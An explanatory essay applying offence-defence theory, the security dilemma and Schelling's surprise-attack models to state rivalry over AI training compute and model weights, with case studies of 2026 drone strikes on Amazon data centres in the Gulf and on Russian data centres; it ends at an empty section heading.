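# Offence, defence and the incentive to strike first in the security of AI compute and model weights

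## What do offence-defence balance, pre-emption and hair trigger mean?

Offence-defence theory is a branch of international relations that studies how the relative ease of attack and defence affects the likelihood of war. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, particularly to two assets that advanced AI programmes depend on: the hardware that trains their models and the files that hold the finished models. If these are easy to attack and hard to protect, states may have reason to strike, sabotage or steal from each other's AI programmes before the other side acts. A related debate is about whether AI, used as a weapon, gives the attacker an advantage in cyber operations and in war.

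Suppose two rival states, X and Y, each have one very large cluster of AI chips, and each could disable the other's with missiles, with malware or by cutting its electricity. A state's training compute is its chips, the data centres that house them and the power that runs them. A training run produces model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Both governments think a coming run may yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might follow.

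Definitions of AGI vary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller also requires AGI to be able to improve itself autonomously, because forecasts of explosive growth and transformed armies depend on that ability.

### Attack and defence as a ratio of costs

The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of defending against it. Suppose Y can put X's cluster out of action for six months with an operation that costs 1 unit, and X would have to spend 10 units on guards, spare transformers and network security to stop it. The balance is then 1 to 10, and X has to spend ten times as much as Y to keep its cluster running.

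In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance in land war as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Under a similar definition by Sean Lynn-Jones, if a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour.

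Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, identified two problems with a fixed ratio of this kind. It implies that if $3 million beats $1 million, then $6 million beats $2 million, which may not be true. For example, a wall along half a border gives little protection because an attacker can go round it, but spending twice as much completes the wall and gives far more than twice the protection. A fixed ratio also treats success as all or nothing, whereas an attack on infrastructure can partly succeed. For instance, Y might stop X's training for a week or for a year.

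Their own measure allows for both points. Let F(A, D) be the success an attacker can expect after spending A against a defender who has spent D, and let S* be the degree of success the attacker wants. Then

R(D) = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

If S* is a six-month delay and it takes 10 units of defence to offset 1 unit of attack, R is 10. A higher R means an easier attack. R can change as X spends more, and it also changes if Y would settle for a one-month delay. Scholars dispute whether anyone can measure such a ratio for real conflicts, but a claim that "the attacker has the advantage" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the attack, the degree of success and the level of defence.

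### The security dilemma and Jervis's four worlds

Two states that are content with what they have might still fight, for reasons that costs alone do not explain. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic explanation, the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe (Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Bars on a house's windows protect the householder without threatening the neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also threaten German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. Similarly, if X trains a model to find vulnerabilities in its own networks, Y has to reckon with a model that can find them in Y's networks too.

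Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Combining these two factors gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: attacking is the best way to protect what one has, and peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors | A security dilemma exists, but states may find security policies that are compatible |
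| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world. Governments believed that attack had a great advantage, saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces, and raced to mobilise once war seemed likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thought that decade would have been doubly stable if leaders had understood their own weapons. Mueller similarly argues that, for deterrence, what leaders believe about a rival's progress towards AGI matters more than the rival's actual pace.

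Jervis placed most periods of history in the top right of the table, because attacking is usually harder than defending, but fortifications usually come with mobile armies that can also advance. He illustrated the bottom row with nuclear missiles on submarines. The missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and navies do not use them to hunt submarines, so one side could build more without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Such a world would be doubly stable as long as submarines stayed hard to find. If navies learned to find them easily, offence would gain the advantage, though a peaceful state could still show restraint by not buying the means to hunt them.

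An AI race probably sits in the top row. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so inspectors could not tell them apart without intruding on a state's military and economic secrets. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) likewise treats advanced AI as broadly neutral between offence and defence. For example, the pattern recognition that spots a network intruder can also help an intruder avoid detection. Y cannot tell from a satellite image which purpose X's cluster serves. Whether the race belongs in the left or the right column is much harder to settle.

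### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack. The textbook case is Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from growing stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor was preventive.

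X would be pre-empting if its engineers found Y's malware in the controls of the cluster's power supply, ready to run that night, and X struck Y first. It would be acting preventively if it struck to hold Y back when Y had made no hostile move but seemed two years from AGI. To pre-empt, X needs to be right about what Y is going to do within hours, whereas to act preventively it needs to be right about a technology that does not yet exist and about how Y would behave once it had it.

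Mueller regards preventive attack as the path to conflict most relevant to an AGI race. He uses the term more loosely than writers on preventive war do, including cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats as well as missile strikes. Henry Kissinger's essay *The Rules on Preventive Force* describes the target of preventive force as a threat that is not yet imminent but could become "potentially overwhelming". Some people describe a rival's AGI in similar terms. Kissinger also thought that preventive force did not apply to relations with an established major nuclear adversary, and the United States and China are such adversaries to each other.

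Preventive and pre-emptive motives can blend. Jervis cites Bismarck, who once compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, but also held that no government convinced war was inevitable would let the enemy choose when it began. If X comes to believe that a clash with Y is certain, a preventive argument for acting this year starts to resemble a pre-emptive one.

### Ease of attack and the advantage of striking first

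Even when attack is cheap, striking first is not always worthwhile. Jervis separated two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which bears mostly on arms races. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, is better off striking or absorbing the other's blow, which bears mostly on whether a crisis turns into a war. Glaser and Kaufmann later argued that the advantage of moving first should be treated as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. First-strike advantage is the difference between how a state fares if it strikes first and how it fares if its rival does.

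With nuclear weapons, the ease of attack and the incentive to strike first can diverge widely. Defence against a large nuclear attack is impossible, so in that sense attack is easy. But the superpowers also had second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which left neither with a reason to go first. Jervis judged the result equivalent to a world in which defence dominates. Deterring a direct attack was also fairly cheap, at less than one per cent of American national product. Unprotected missiles and many kinds of bomber create an incentive to strike first, because their owner must use them before the enemy destroys them.

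A calculation with invented scores shows how this works in a crisis. Peace is worth 100 to X. If X strikes first it ends up with 60, because even a successful war does it damage, and if Y strikes first X ends up with 10. The first-strike advantage is 50. X then receives a warning that Y is about to attack, and thinks the warning has a probability p of being true. Waiting is worth 10p + 100(1 − p) on average, so striking is better once p passes 40/90, or about 44 per cent.

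Suppose instead that striking first would leave X almost unharmed, with a score of 90. The threshold falls to 10/90, about 11 per cent, so X would attack even if it thought the warning was probably false. X is then in a hair-trigger posture, in which a state would attack on brief, uncertain warning because waiting looks too dangerous.

Protection raises the level of certainty X needs before it strikes. Suppose that striking first is again worth 60, but X has a reserve cluster in another country, so that absorbing Y's attack leaves it with 50 rather than 10. X now needs to be 80 per cent sure that Y will attack. If absorbing the attack left X with 60, it would have no reason to go first even if it knew that a warning was true. When the same holds for Y, neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, a condition called crisis stability. Jervis expressed the underlying idea by saying that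 states need not react to the first ambiguous sign of threat if a surprise attack cannot destroy them.

Destroying a missile silo removes a weapon that could have been used to retaliate. If X attacks Y's training cluster, however, Y normally keeps its missiles, submarines and hackers, and can respond by disabling X's cluster. Both clusters end up disabled whichever state attacks first, so attack can be very easy while the first-strike advantage stays small. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, relies on such attacks being feasible. The first-strike advantage would grow if Y's means of retaliation came to depend on models that run in its cluster. X could then disarm Y by hitting a data centre, which would create the same incentive to strike first as vulnerable bombers do.

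### Three balances

So far the target has been hardware, but much of the argument about AI and the attacker's advantage concerns other things. Writers often conflate destroying compute, stealing weights and using AI in fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance, because each balance is specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found that the phrase has several meanings even within cyber security. It can refer to the likelihood of war, spending, damage, coercive leverage, or inconvenience such as having to remember thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable.

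Destroying compute deprives the owner of an asset and gains the attacker time, whereas stealing weights gives the attacker a working copy and leaves the owner with the original, perhaps unaware of the theft. Defending against one attack can make the other easier. If X spreads its training over ten sites, Y needs ten successful strikes instead of one. But copies of the weights may then sit in ten buildings with ten sets of staff, and a thief needs to get into only one.

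A state that hopes to steal a rival's AI work also has a reason not to destroy it. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to follow closely behind American developers and exploit their work. In that case, they would prioritise espionage and might see a preventive attack as counterproductive.

When states use AI to fight, the target may be a tank column, a power grid or a rival's data centre. Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender probably depends on the kind of fighting. By an old rule of thumb, an invading army needs to be three times the size of the defending one. In cyber operations, many specialists believe the attacker has the advantage, though Lohn stresses that there is no consensus. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defence in conventional war if several states had it, because it would improve surveillance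 and targeting while attackers would still have to cross open ground to take territory.

Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones can raise the losses of a force invading Taiwan and complicate its supply, provided that Taiwan buys them cost-effectively, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine. Corsi and colleagues make the more general point that a single AI system can favour offence in one domain and defence in another.

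Suppose AI-guided drones let Y hold its coast for a third of what X spends on an invasion, while X can still disable Y's cluster for a tenth of what it would cost Y to protect it. Y is fairly safe from conquest but badly exposed to sabotage. X has little to gain from invading, but it might well try sabotage even at poor odds. Mueller points out that some ways of attacking AI targets need very little investment, so a low chance of success does little to deter them.

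## When does an attacker's advantage lead states to strike first?

Suppose that X and Y can each disable the other's cluster, that both would rather leave each other alone, and that both know this. Neither has an obvious reason to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of situation in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether a small temptation on each side to strike first could grow in this way into an attack that neither wanted.

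### A game between two states that prefer peace

In the game below, each state either waits or strikes. The first number in each cell is X's score and the second is Y's.

| | Y waits | Y strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **X waits** | 10, 10 | −20, 8 |
| **X strikes** | 8, −20 | −10, −10 |

Both states do best if both wait. If X were certain that Y would wait, X would wait too, because waiting would give it 10 and striking only 8. But if X were certain that Y would strike, X would also strike, because striking would give it −10 and waiting −20. Peace and war are therefore both stable, because in either case neither state gains by changing course alone.

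Usually X is not certain. Let p be the probability, in X's judgement, that Y will strike. On average,

waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

striking is worth 8(1 − p) − 10p = 8 − 18p

Striking is better for X when 12p is greater than 2, that is, when p is above 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Just above that threshold, X would attack even though it thought there was almost a five-in-six chance that Y meant to leave it alone.

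If a state that waits while the other strikes scores −11 instead of −20, perhaps because it has spare capacity elsewhere, and the other scores stay the same, waiting is worth 10 − 21p to X. Striking is then better only when p exceeds 2/3. A surprise attack still earns the attacker 8, so it is as tempting as before, but the probability that Y will strike must now be four times as high for striking to be X's better choice.

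By Schelling's general rule, X should strike when the odds that Y will attack are higher than the loss from striking needlessly divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. In the first version of the game, X loses 2 points by striking needlessly (10 minus 8) and 10 by wrongly waiting (−10 minus −20), so the threshold is odds of 1 to 5. In the second version, X loses only 1 point by wrongly waiting, so the threshold is odds of 2 to 1.

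Ease of attack does affect the threshold. If a needless strike were worth 9 to X rather than 8, the original threshold of 1/6 would fall to 1/11. If it were worth more than 10, X would attack even if it did not fear Y, which would be ordinary aggression rather than pre-emption. But when both states prefer peace, an easy attack is dangerous mainly because of what a state could lose by waiting. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling therefore wanted the United States to have nuclear forces that could survive an attack and so did not have to be launched at the first alarm.

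### Why fear does not simply multiply

X can use the threshold to decide what to do once it has estimated p, but p depends partly on what Y expects X to do. Schelling first tried to model this with an endless series of probabilities: the chance that Y really wants to attack, the chance that Y thinks X wants to, the chance that Y thinks X thinks Y wants to, and so on. He gave this up because the first few probabilities don't determine the rest, so each has to be guessed separately.

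He replaced the series with one number for each state, the chance that it will attack when it should not. Both states know both numbers. Its leaders might be irrational, its rival might have misjudged what it wants, or someone might launch an attack by mistake.

Suppose this chance is 10 per cent for both states in the original game. That is below the threshold of 1/6, so neither state has a reason to strike. Each can see that this is true of the other, so neither needs to worry that the other will attack out of fear. The risk each state faces therefore stays at 10 per cent.

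If Y's number is 20 per cent, however, X should strike. Y's leaders may still want peace, but they can work out that X will attack, so they attack as well. War is now certain, even if X's own number is zero. Schelling concluded that between calculating players, fear either leaves the probability of attack where it started or raises it to certainty.

He got the same result when the players moved in turn, although small risks could then add up. If Y has a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake at each of its next ten turns, the chance that it does so at least once is about 18 per cent. That is over the threshold, so X does best to attack at the start. A long rivalry can therefore be unstable even if an unprovoked attack is unlikely at any particular moment.

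Calm calculation alone does not produce a gradual spiral of fear. If the householder's nervousness makes him more likely to shoot, the burglar sees this and gets more nervous, which frightens the householder further. Schelling thought a committee could behave similarly, because its members have different thresholds for attacking and the result of a vote may depend on who is absent that day.

An imperfect warning system can produce the same spiral between states that do calculate. On a fixed budget, a system that misses fewer real attacks will raise more false alarms. If one state grows more afraid of the other, it will act on weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other state a reason to act on weaker evidence too. Both would be safer if they agreed to require stronger evidence, but neither can see the instructions the other has given its officers.

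Schelling also showed that a state can benefit from being unable to surprise its rival. In his version of the game, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a war in which both attack 0. Suppose X has a 20 per cent chance of attacking when it should not, and Y a 60 per cent chance. X's best choice is to attack. Y foresees this and attacks too, so both score 0. If X could not surprise Y, it would gain nothing by attacking, so it would wait, and its expected score would be 0.08.

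He compared the two states to business partners who don't quite trust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### Room for a bargain

The states in this game cannot negotiate, but real rivals usually can, and war is costly for both sides. According to Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preemptive War*, states that can bargain go to war only if the advantage of striking first is greater than the costs of fighting, which is a demanding condition.

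Suppose X and Y are in dispute over something worth 100, and each would lose 15 in value by fighting a war. If each would win half the time regardless of who attacked first, each could expect 50 − 15 = 35 from war. Both would then prefer any settlement that gives X between 35 and 65. Now suppose that whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time. Each could expect 45 by attacking first, so the range of acceptable settlements shrinks to between 45 and 55. If the first striker wins 70 per cent of the time, each could expect 55 by attacking first. A settlement would have to give each at least 55, or 110 in total, but there is only 100 to share, so at least one of them would always gain by launching a surprise attack.

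Advantages that large are rare, so Game Theory 101 predicts that pre-emptive war will be uncommon. Smaller advantages can still contribute to war because they leave less room for a deal, which another dispute could then prevent.

### Van Evera's case that easy conquest causes war

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, makes the much broader claim that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. The incentive to strike first is only one of his ten reasons. When conquest is easy, even fairly moderate states are tempted by aggression, while insecure states expand to protect themselves and resist each other's gains more fiercely. Governments keep more secrets and negotiate less, since a rival that cheats could do more harm. They also build arms faster and prefer to present others with a fait accompli, a sudden move that they cannot take back without losing face. A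 state that expects to fall behind also has a stronger case for preventive war.

His argument about striking first rests on force ratios. Suppose the balance of forces between two states reverses, from 2 to 1 in X's favour to 2 to 1 in Y's. If an attacker needs a 3 to 1 advantage to conquer, neither state could conquer the other before or after the change. If 1.5 to 1 is enough, X could conquer Y before the change, and Y could conquer X after it. A surprise attack that destroys part of the enemy's army is one way to shift the ratio, so a state gains much more from striking first when conquest needs only a small advantage.

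The formal model in Trager (2024), *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, supports the general direction of this claim. Trager starts with a single encounter in which arms and the costs of war are fixed, then lets the states meet repeatedly and choose their arms, and finally models war as a series of operations. As the balance shifts from an extreme defensive advantage to an extreme offensive one, the game leaves its peaceful equilibrium.

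By "offence" Van Evera means taking and holding territory, and by "offence dominance" he means only that this is easier than usual, because conquering is almost never easier than defending. Disabling a data centre takes no territory, so if X blacks out Y's cluster, X does not gain a base from which to attack the next one, as an army does when it captures a fortress. Several of Van Evera's ten reasons depend on each conquest making the next easier, so they do not automatically apply to sabotage. His arguments about secrecy and failed negotiation apply more easily.

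### Objections to the theory

Critics have long complained that the offence-defence balance has no agreed definition. Jack Levy, in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), found that writers had defined it by the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the relative cost of attack and defence, and the incentive to strike first, among other things. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful. A hypothesis that is plausible under one definition can be trivial under another. For instance, the claim that an offensive advantage encourages states to strike first is true by definition if "offensive advantage" means an incentive to strike first.

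Keir Lieber's article *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) questioned whether technology has the effects that offence-defence theory predicts. Under the theory, railways and tanks should help attackers by improving mobility, while modern artillery, small arms and nuclear weapons should help defenders by adding firepower. Lieber found little sign that this balance determined how wars went or whether leaders chose to fight. For example, the superpowers kept seeking a nuclear advantage long after the theory implied they could relax.

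Stephen Biddle objects that how armies use their weapons matters more than which weapons they have. In *Military Power* (2004) he calls this force employment, meaning doctrine and tactics such as dispersion, cover, and holding reserves well behind the front. Two battles ended in the opposite way to what the technology alone would suggest. In March 1918 German troops broke through the British lines, in a war famous for its defensive technology. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood in Normandy, three British armoured divisions with heavy air support failed to break through a deep German defence.

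James Fearon argued that an offensive advantage might even make war less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. If conquest is easy, losing a war may mean losing the state, so governments should be more careful about starting one. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), he also found the historical evidence mixed. Van Evera accepted that Fearon's argument was logically sound but replied that there are very few historical examples of policymakers treating an offensive advantage as a reason for caution.

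### What the theory's defenders reply

Glaser and Kaufmann answer the complaint about measurement by applying their cost ratio to a particular pair of states. Analysts then don't have to sort weapons into offensive and defensive types, which critics had rightly called hopeless. They estimate how a campaign would go and what forces each side would need, as military planners already do. Glaser and Kaufmann also assume that both states use their forces about as well as they could, so that differences in skill don't affect the balance.

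Under that assumption, the British failure at Goodwood may reflect how well each army fought rather than the offence-defence balance. This protects the concept but makes it somewhat less useful, because if real armies often fall short of the best available tactics, even a correctly measured balance may predict their battles badly. The balance may better predict what a well-informed government would plan to do than what happens once fighting starts.

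*Is there a meaningful offense-defense balance of technological, geographical, and human factors*, a later defence of the concept, argues that the balance affects conflict by changing how well states can deter one another. Its examples are the difficulty of attacking across water, the German blitzkrieg and new means of destroying nuclear forces. States may compete all the time, but they are more likely to fight when technology and geography make aggression look feasible. The article does not claim that states can escape the security dilemma by making their defensive intentions visible.

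Lohn thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI will shift the balance than where it stands now, since governments will want to push it towards defence in either case. But the direction of a shift does not determine whether anyone will strike. In the game above, if a shift towards the attacker raised the score for a surprise strike from 2 to 4, X would still strike only if p exceeded 3/8, while a shift that changed −11 to −20 would lower the threshold from 2/3 to 1/6.

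### How often states have struck first

Pre-emptive wars are rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the near future. He found three among the 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Other motives also played a part in each.

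*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure. It covers 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars and classes 19 to 33 per cent of them as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The share rises over time, from 15 to 18 per cent in 1815–1900 to between 30 and 39 per cent after 1945. The two counts are compatible because this one includes preventive wars as well as pre-emptive ones. If Reiter is right about pre-emption, most of the 23 must have been preventive, and fear of a rival's future strength has started far more wars than fear of an imminent attack.

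Reiter's explanation is that striking first harms a state politically in ways that simple models leave out. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's government knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but it decided not to strike first, partly because it wanted to be sure of American support. In the game, looking like the aggressor lowers the payoff from striking first, and it may do so even when the warning of an attack is accurate.

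The count of three pre-emptive wars out of 67 is reassuring, but it omits occasions when leaders came close to pre-empting and stopped, as well as attacks that fall short of war. The usual threshold for an interstate war is a thousand battle deaths, and a state could wreck a rival's data centre with malware without killing anyone. States might therefore be much readier to pre-empt by sabotage than they have been by invasion, without this appearing in a count of wars.

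### The dispute over 1914

The First World War is the most important case for the theory, and historians disagree about it. In *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), Van Evera argued that armies, civilian leaders and the public all shared the mistaken faith in attack that Jervis described. This faith made small delays look fatal. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully deploy its army. Once Russia began to mobilise, Germany therefore had limited time to carry out its plan. Russia's generals were equally afraid of mobilising too late.

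Scott Sagan, in *1914 Revisited* (1986), disputed that the offensive plans were irrational. Russia had to attack Germany early to help France, and if every ally had stayed behind its own defences, Germany could have beaten them one at a time. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), doubted that military timetables had made the statesmen lose control of events, because the leaders who ordered mobilisation understood that it would probably mean war.

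Lieber went further in *The New History of World War I* (2007). He argued that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and expected a long and bloody war, and that illusions about a quick victory therefore cannot explain their choice. If he is right, Reiter's list of three pre-emptive wars shrinks to two, and the theory loses its best example of fear turning a crisis into a war. But Van Evera's account requires only that enough leaders thought the side that moved late would suffer badly, not that all of them expected a short war. The hurry of late July 1914 is some evidence that enough of them did fear moving late.

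Van Evera thinks that states imagine an offensive advantage more often than they have one, and that imagined advantages have had more effect on war than real ones. Karl Mueller raises the same concern in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, pointing out that a state might attack because it feared its rival was close to an AGI-enabled disarming strike, even if no such strike was technically possible. Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, gives a similar warning there.

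### When fear of attack would lead to a strike on AI

Fear alone can make X strike Y's programme only if going second is much worse for X than an exchange in which both sides attack. Attacks on compute often don't meet this condition, because X can normally disable Y's cluster in return. The game then resembles the version with −11. It moves closer to the version with −20 if Y's attack would also destroy X's ability to reply, or if Y's cluster is so well protected that X could never catch up. If only one state is well protected, the other can therefore become more nervous.

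For X to strike first, a needless attack must also seem little worse than peace. Between nuclear powers, a missile strike on a data centre could hardly be worth 8 when peace is worth 10. Sabotage that the attacker expects to hide might be, since it avoids most of the political damage that Reiter describes. Even then, X would strike only if it had some reason to put the chance of an attack by Y above its threshold, and too little time to check the evidence or reach a bargain. Otherwise, X would do better to add guards and spare capacity, which reduce the damage if it is wrong about Y.

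The threat of model weight theft gives states much less reason to strike first. If X steals Y's weights, Y can still steal X's, so fear of theft is a reason for X to protect its own weights. X may still want to steal early for other reasons, such as expecting Y's security to improve.

The payoffs come closest to −20 when AI is a weapon that could destroy the other side's means of retaliation. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could never test the whole operation in advance and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect critical systems from outside networks. A government that shared his doubts would have little reason to strike first, but this would reassure its rival only if the rival believed the government had those doubts.

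## How easily can a rival's training compute be disabled, and for how long?

In 2026 Iran and Ukraine used drones to put large data centres out of action. Iran damaged three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March, and Ukraine hit five sites in Russia in October, including two that housed supercomputers for training AI models. A great power's largest cluster would differ from these sites in important ways, but the attacks give some idea of how such damage happens and how long it lasts.

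### What a training site depends on

A large training site needs chips, electricity, cooling, a network and staff, and it stops if any of them is missing for long. The chips turn nearly all the power they draw into heat, so they cannot run without cooling. The network matters more than in an ordinary data centre because in standard training all the chips work on one model and exchange results at every step. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that a single failed or slow component can therefore stall the whole system. Engineers can usually replace a part and resume from a saved copy of the model. If the building burns, they need another site for any surviving chips.

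Because fast links work best over short distances, developers put as many chips as they can in one place. The research institute Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*). Its capacity was about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Emirati company G42 is leading plans for a campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with more than five times that capacity.

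Large data centres are hard to hide, as the Associated Press noted in *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (WTOP News, 2026). Their guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but do nothing against missiles. A later Associated Press report, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (Fortune, 2026), called data centres softer targets than oil refineries, because even a drone with a fairly light explosive load can do lasting damage.

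Much of a developer's compute can be at a single site. The Russian technology company Yandex has three supercomputers, with peak capacities of 29.42, 20.03 and 20.64 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. The first two were at the same site in Sasovo, which therefore had about 71 per cent of the total capacity.

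### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The first strike came on 1 March 2026, early in the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, said at first only that "objects" had struck a data centre in the UAE and started a fire. The fire department cut power to the building and shut off its generators while putting out the fire, according to the trade publication Capacity. The next day, in a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, AWS said drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it.

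AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and further damage from water used in firefighting. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech report, gives more detail from an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. At the worst-hit site, 14 racks of servers were out of service, five more were affected, and the cooling had failed. The document describes the damage at a second site as an indirect hit and a small fire, which is milder than AWS's public statement. Nineteen racks are a small part of a large data centre, so damage to the building and its services, such as power and cooling, probably caused much of the disruption.

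AWS divides each region into at least three zones, physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other, so that if a fire or power cut disables one, the others can take over its work. This protection also failed in the UAE, where the attacks disabled two of the three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that AWS's core services had outages because standard recovery plans did not allow for losing two zones together. Customers with backups elsewhere did much better. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery platform, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back.

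The war continued while AWS was trying to make repairs. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and a further attack in April damaged a second zone there, after which the whole region became unavailable. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened US companies by name and claimed responsibility for an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to bring in.

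In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three UAE zones, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS had tried every way to recover the data that customers had left in Bahrain, though most had moved theirs before April. In the UAE it was still replacing equipment and trying to recover the other two zones. The situation had not improved by 26 October, nearly eight months after the first strike, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). AWS had promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

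Iran struck commercial cloud sites during a war and was not trying to stop a training project. Its officials justified their threats by accusing technology companies of helping the United States and Israel to fight. The strikes are good evidence of how badly a few drones can damage a data centre, but weaker evidence of how much time a developer would lose. Amazon could serve its customers from other regions, so it had less reason to rebuild quickly in a war zone than a government would have if it lost its main training cluster.

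### The strikes on Russian data centres

Ukraine's attacks hit sites more closely linked to AI training. On 8 October 2026 its drones hit Yandex's site at Sasovo. The next day they hit the company's largest data centre, in the Kaluga region, and on 11 October the site in Vladimir that housed the third supercomputer. Within days Ukraine had also attacked a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main domestic rival in AI, and another that served the social network VKontakte.

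Russia had been bombing Ukrainian data centres for weeks, and President Zelensky called the Kaluga attack "our tit-for-tat response", according to the Reuters report *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Reuters presented the Sberbank strike as an attack on Russia's AI ambitions, in CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026). The news site Meduza cautioned that the drones at Sasovo might have been aiming for the neighbouring industrial plant, which does defence work, according to Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra*. Ukraine may have been trying partly to slow Russian AI, but retaliation and economic damage are enough to explain the campaign.

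The Russian opposition outlet T-invariant reported that soot had got into the server racks and that all three supercomputers had shut down indefinitely. It estimated that cleaning the servers could take half a year and that sanctions would stretch the replacement of damaged Nvidia chips over years (UA.News, *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*, 2026). Yandex contradicted this on 26 October, saying that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). Nobody has independently confirmed either account, and Yandex has an obvious interest in playing down the damage. But even by its own account, the machines were still offline 18 days after the first strike.

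The difference between the two accounts greatly affects how long a strike delays a rival. If the chips survive, the owner needs a new building with power and cooling. If they burn, it also needs new chips, which Russia cannot easily buy. The Sberbank site was still under construction when the drones hit it, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Russian state media had reported that it would house the country's biggest supercomputer from 2027. If the supercomputer had not yet arrived, Sberbank may be able to install it somewhere else.

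### The cost of drones and the cost of air defence

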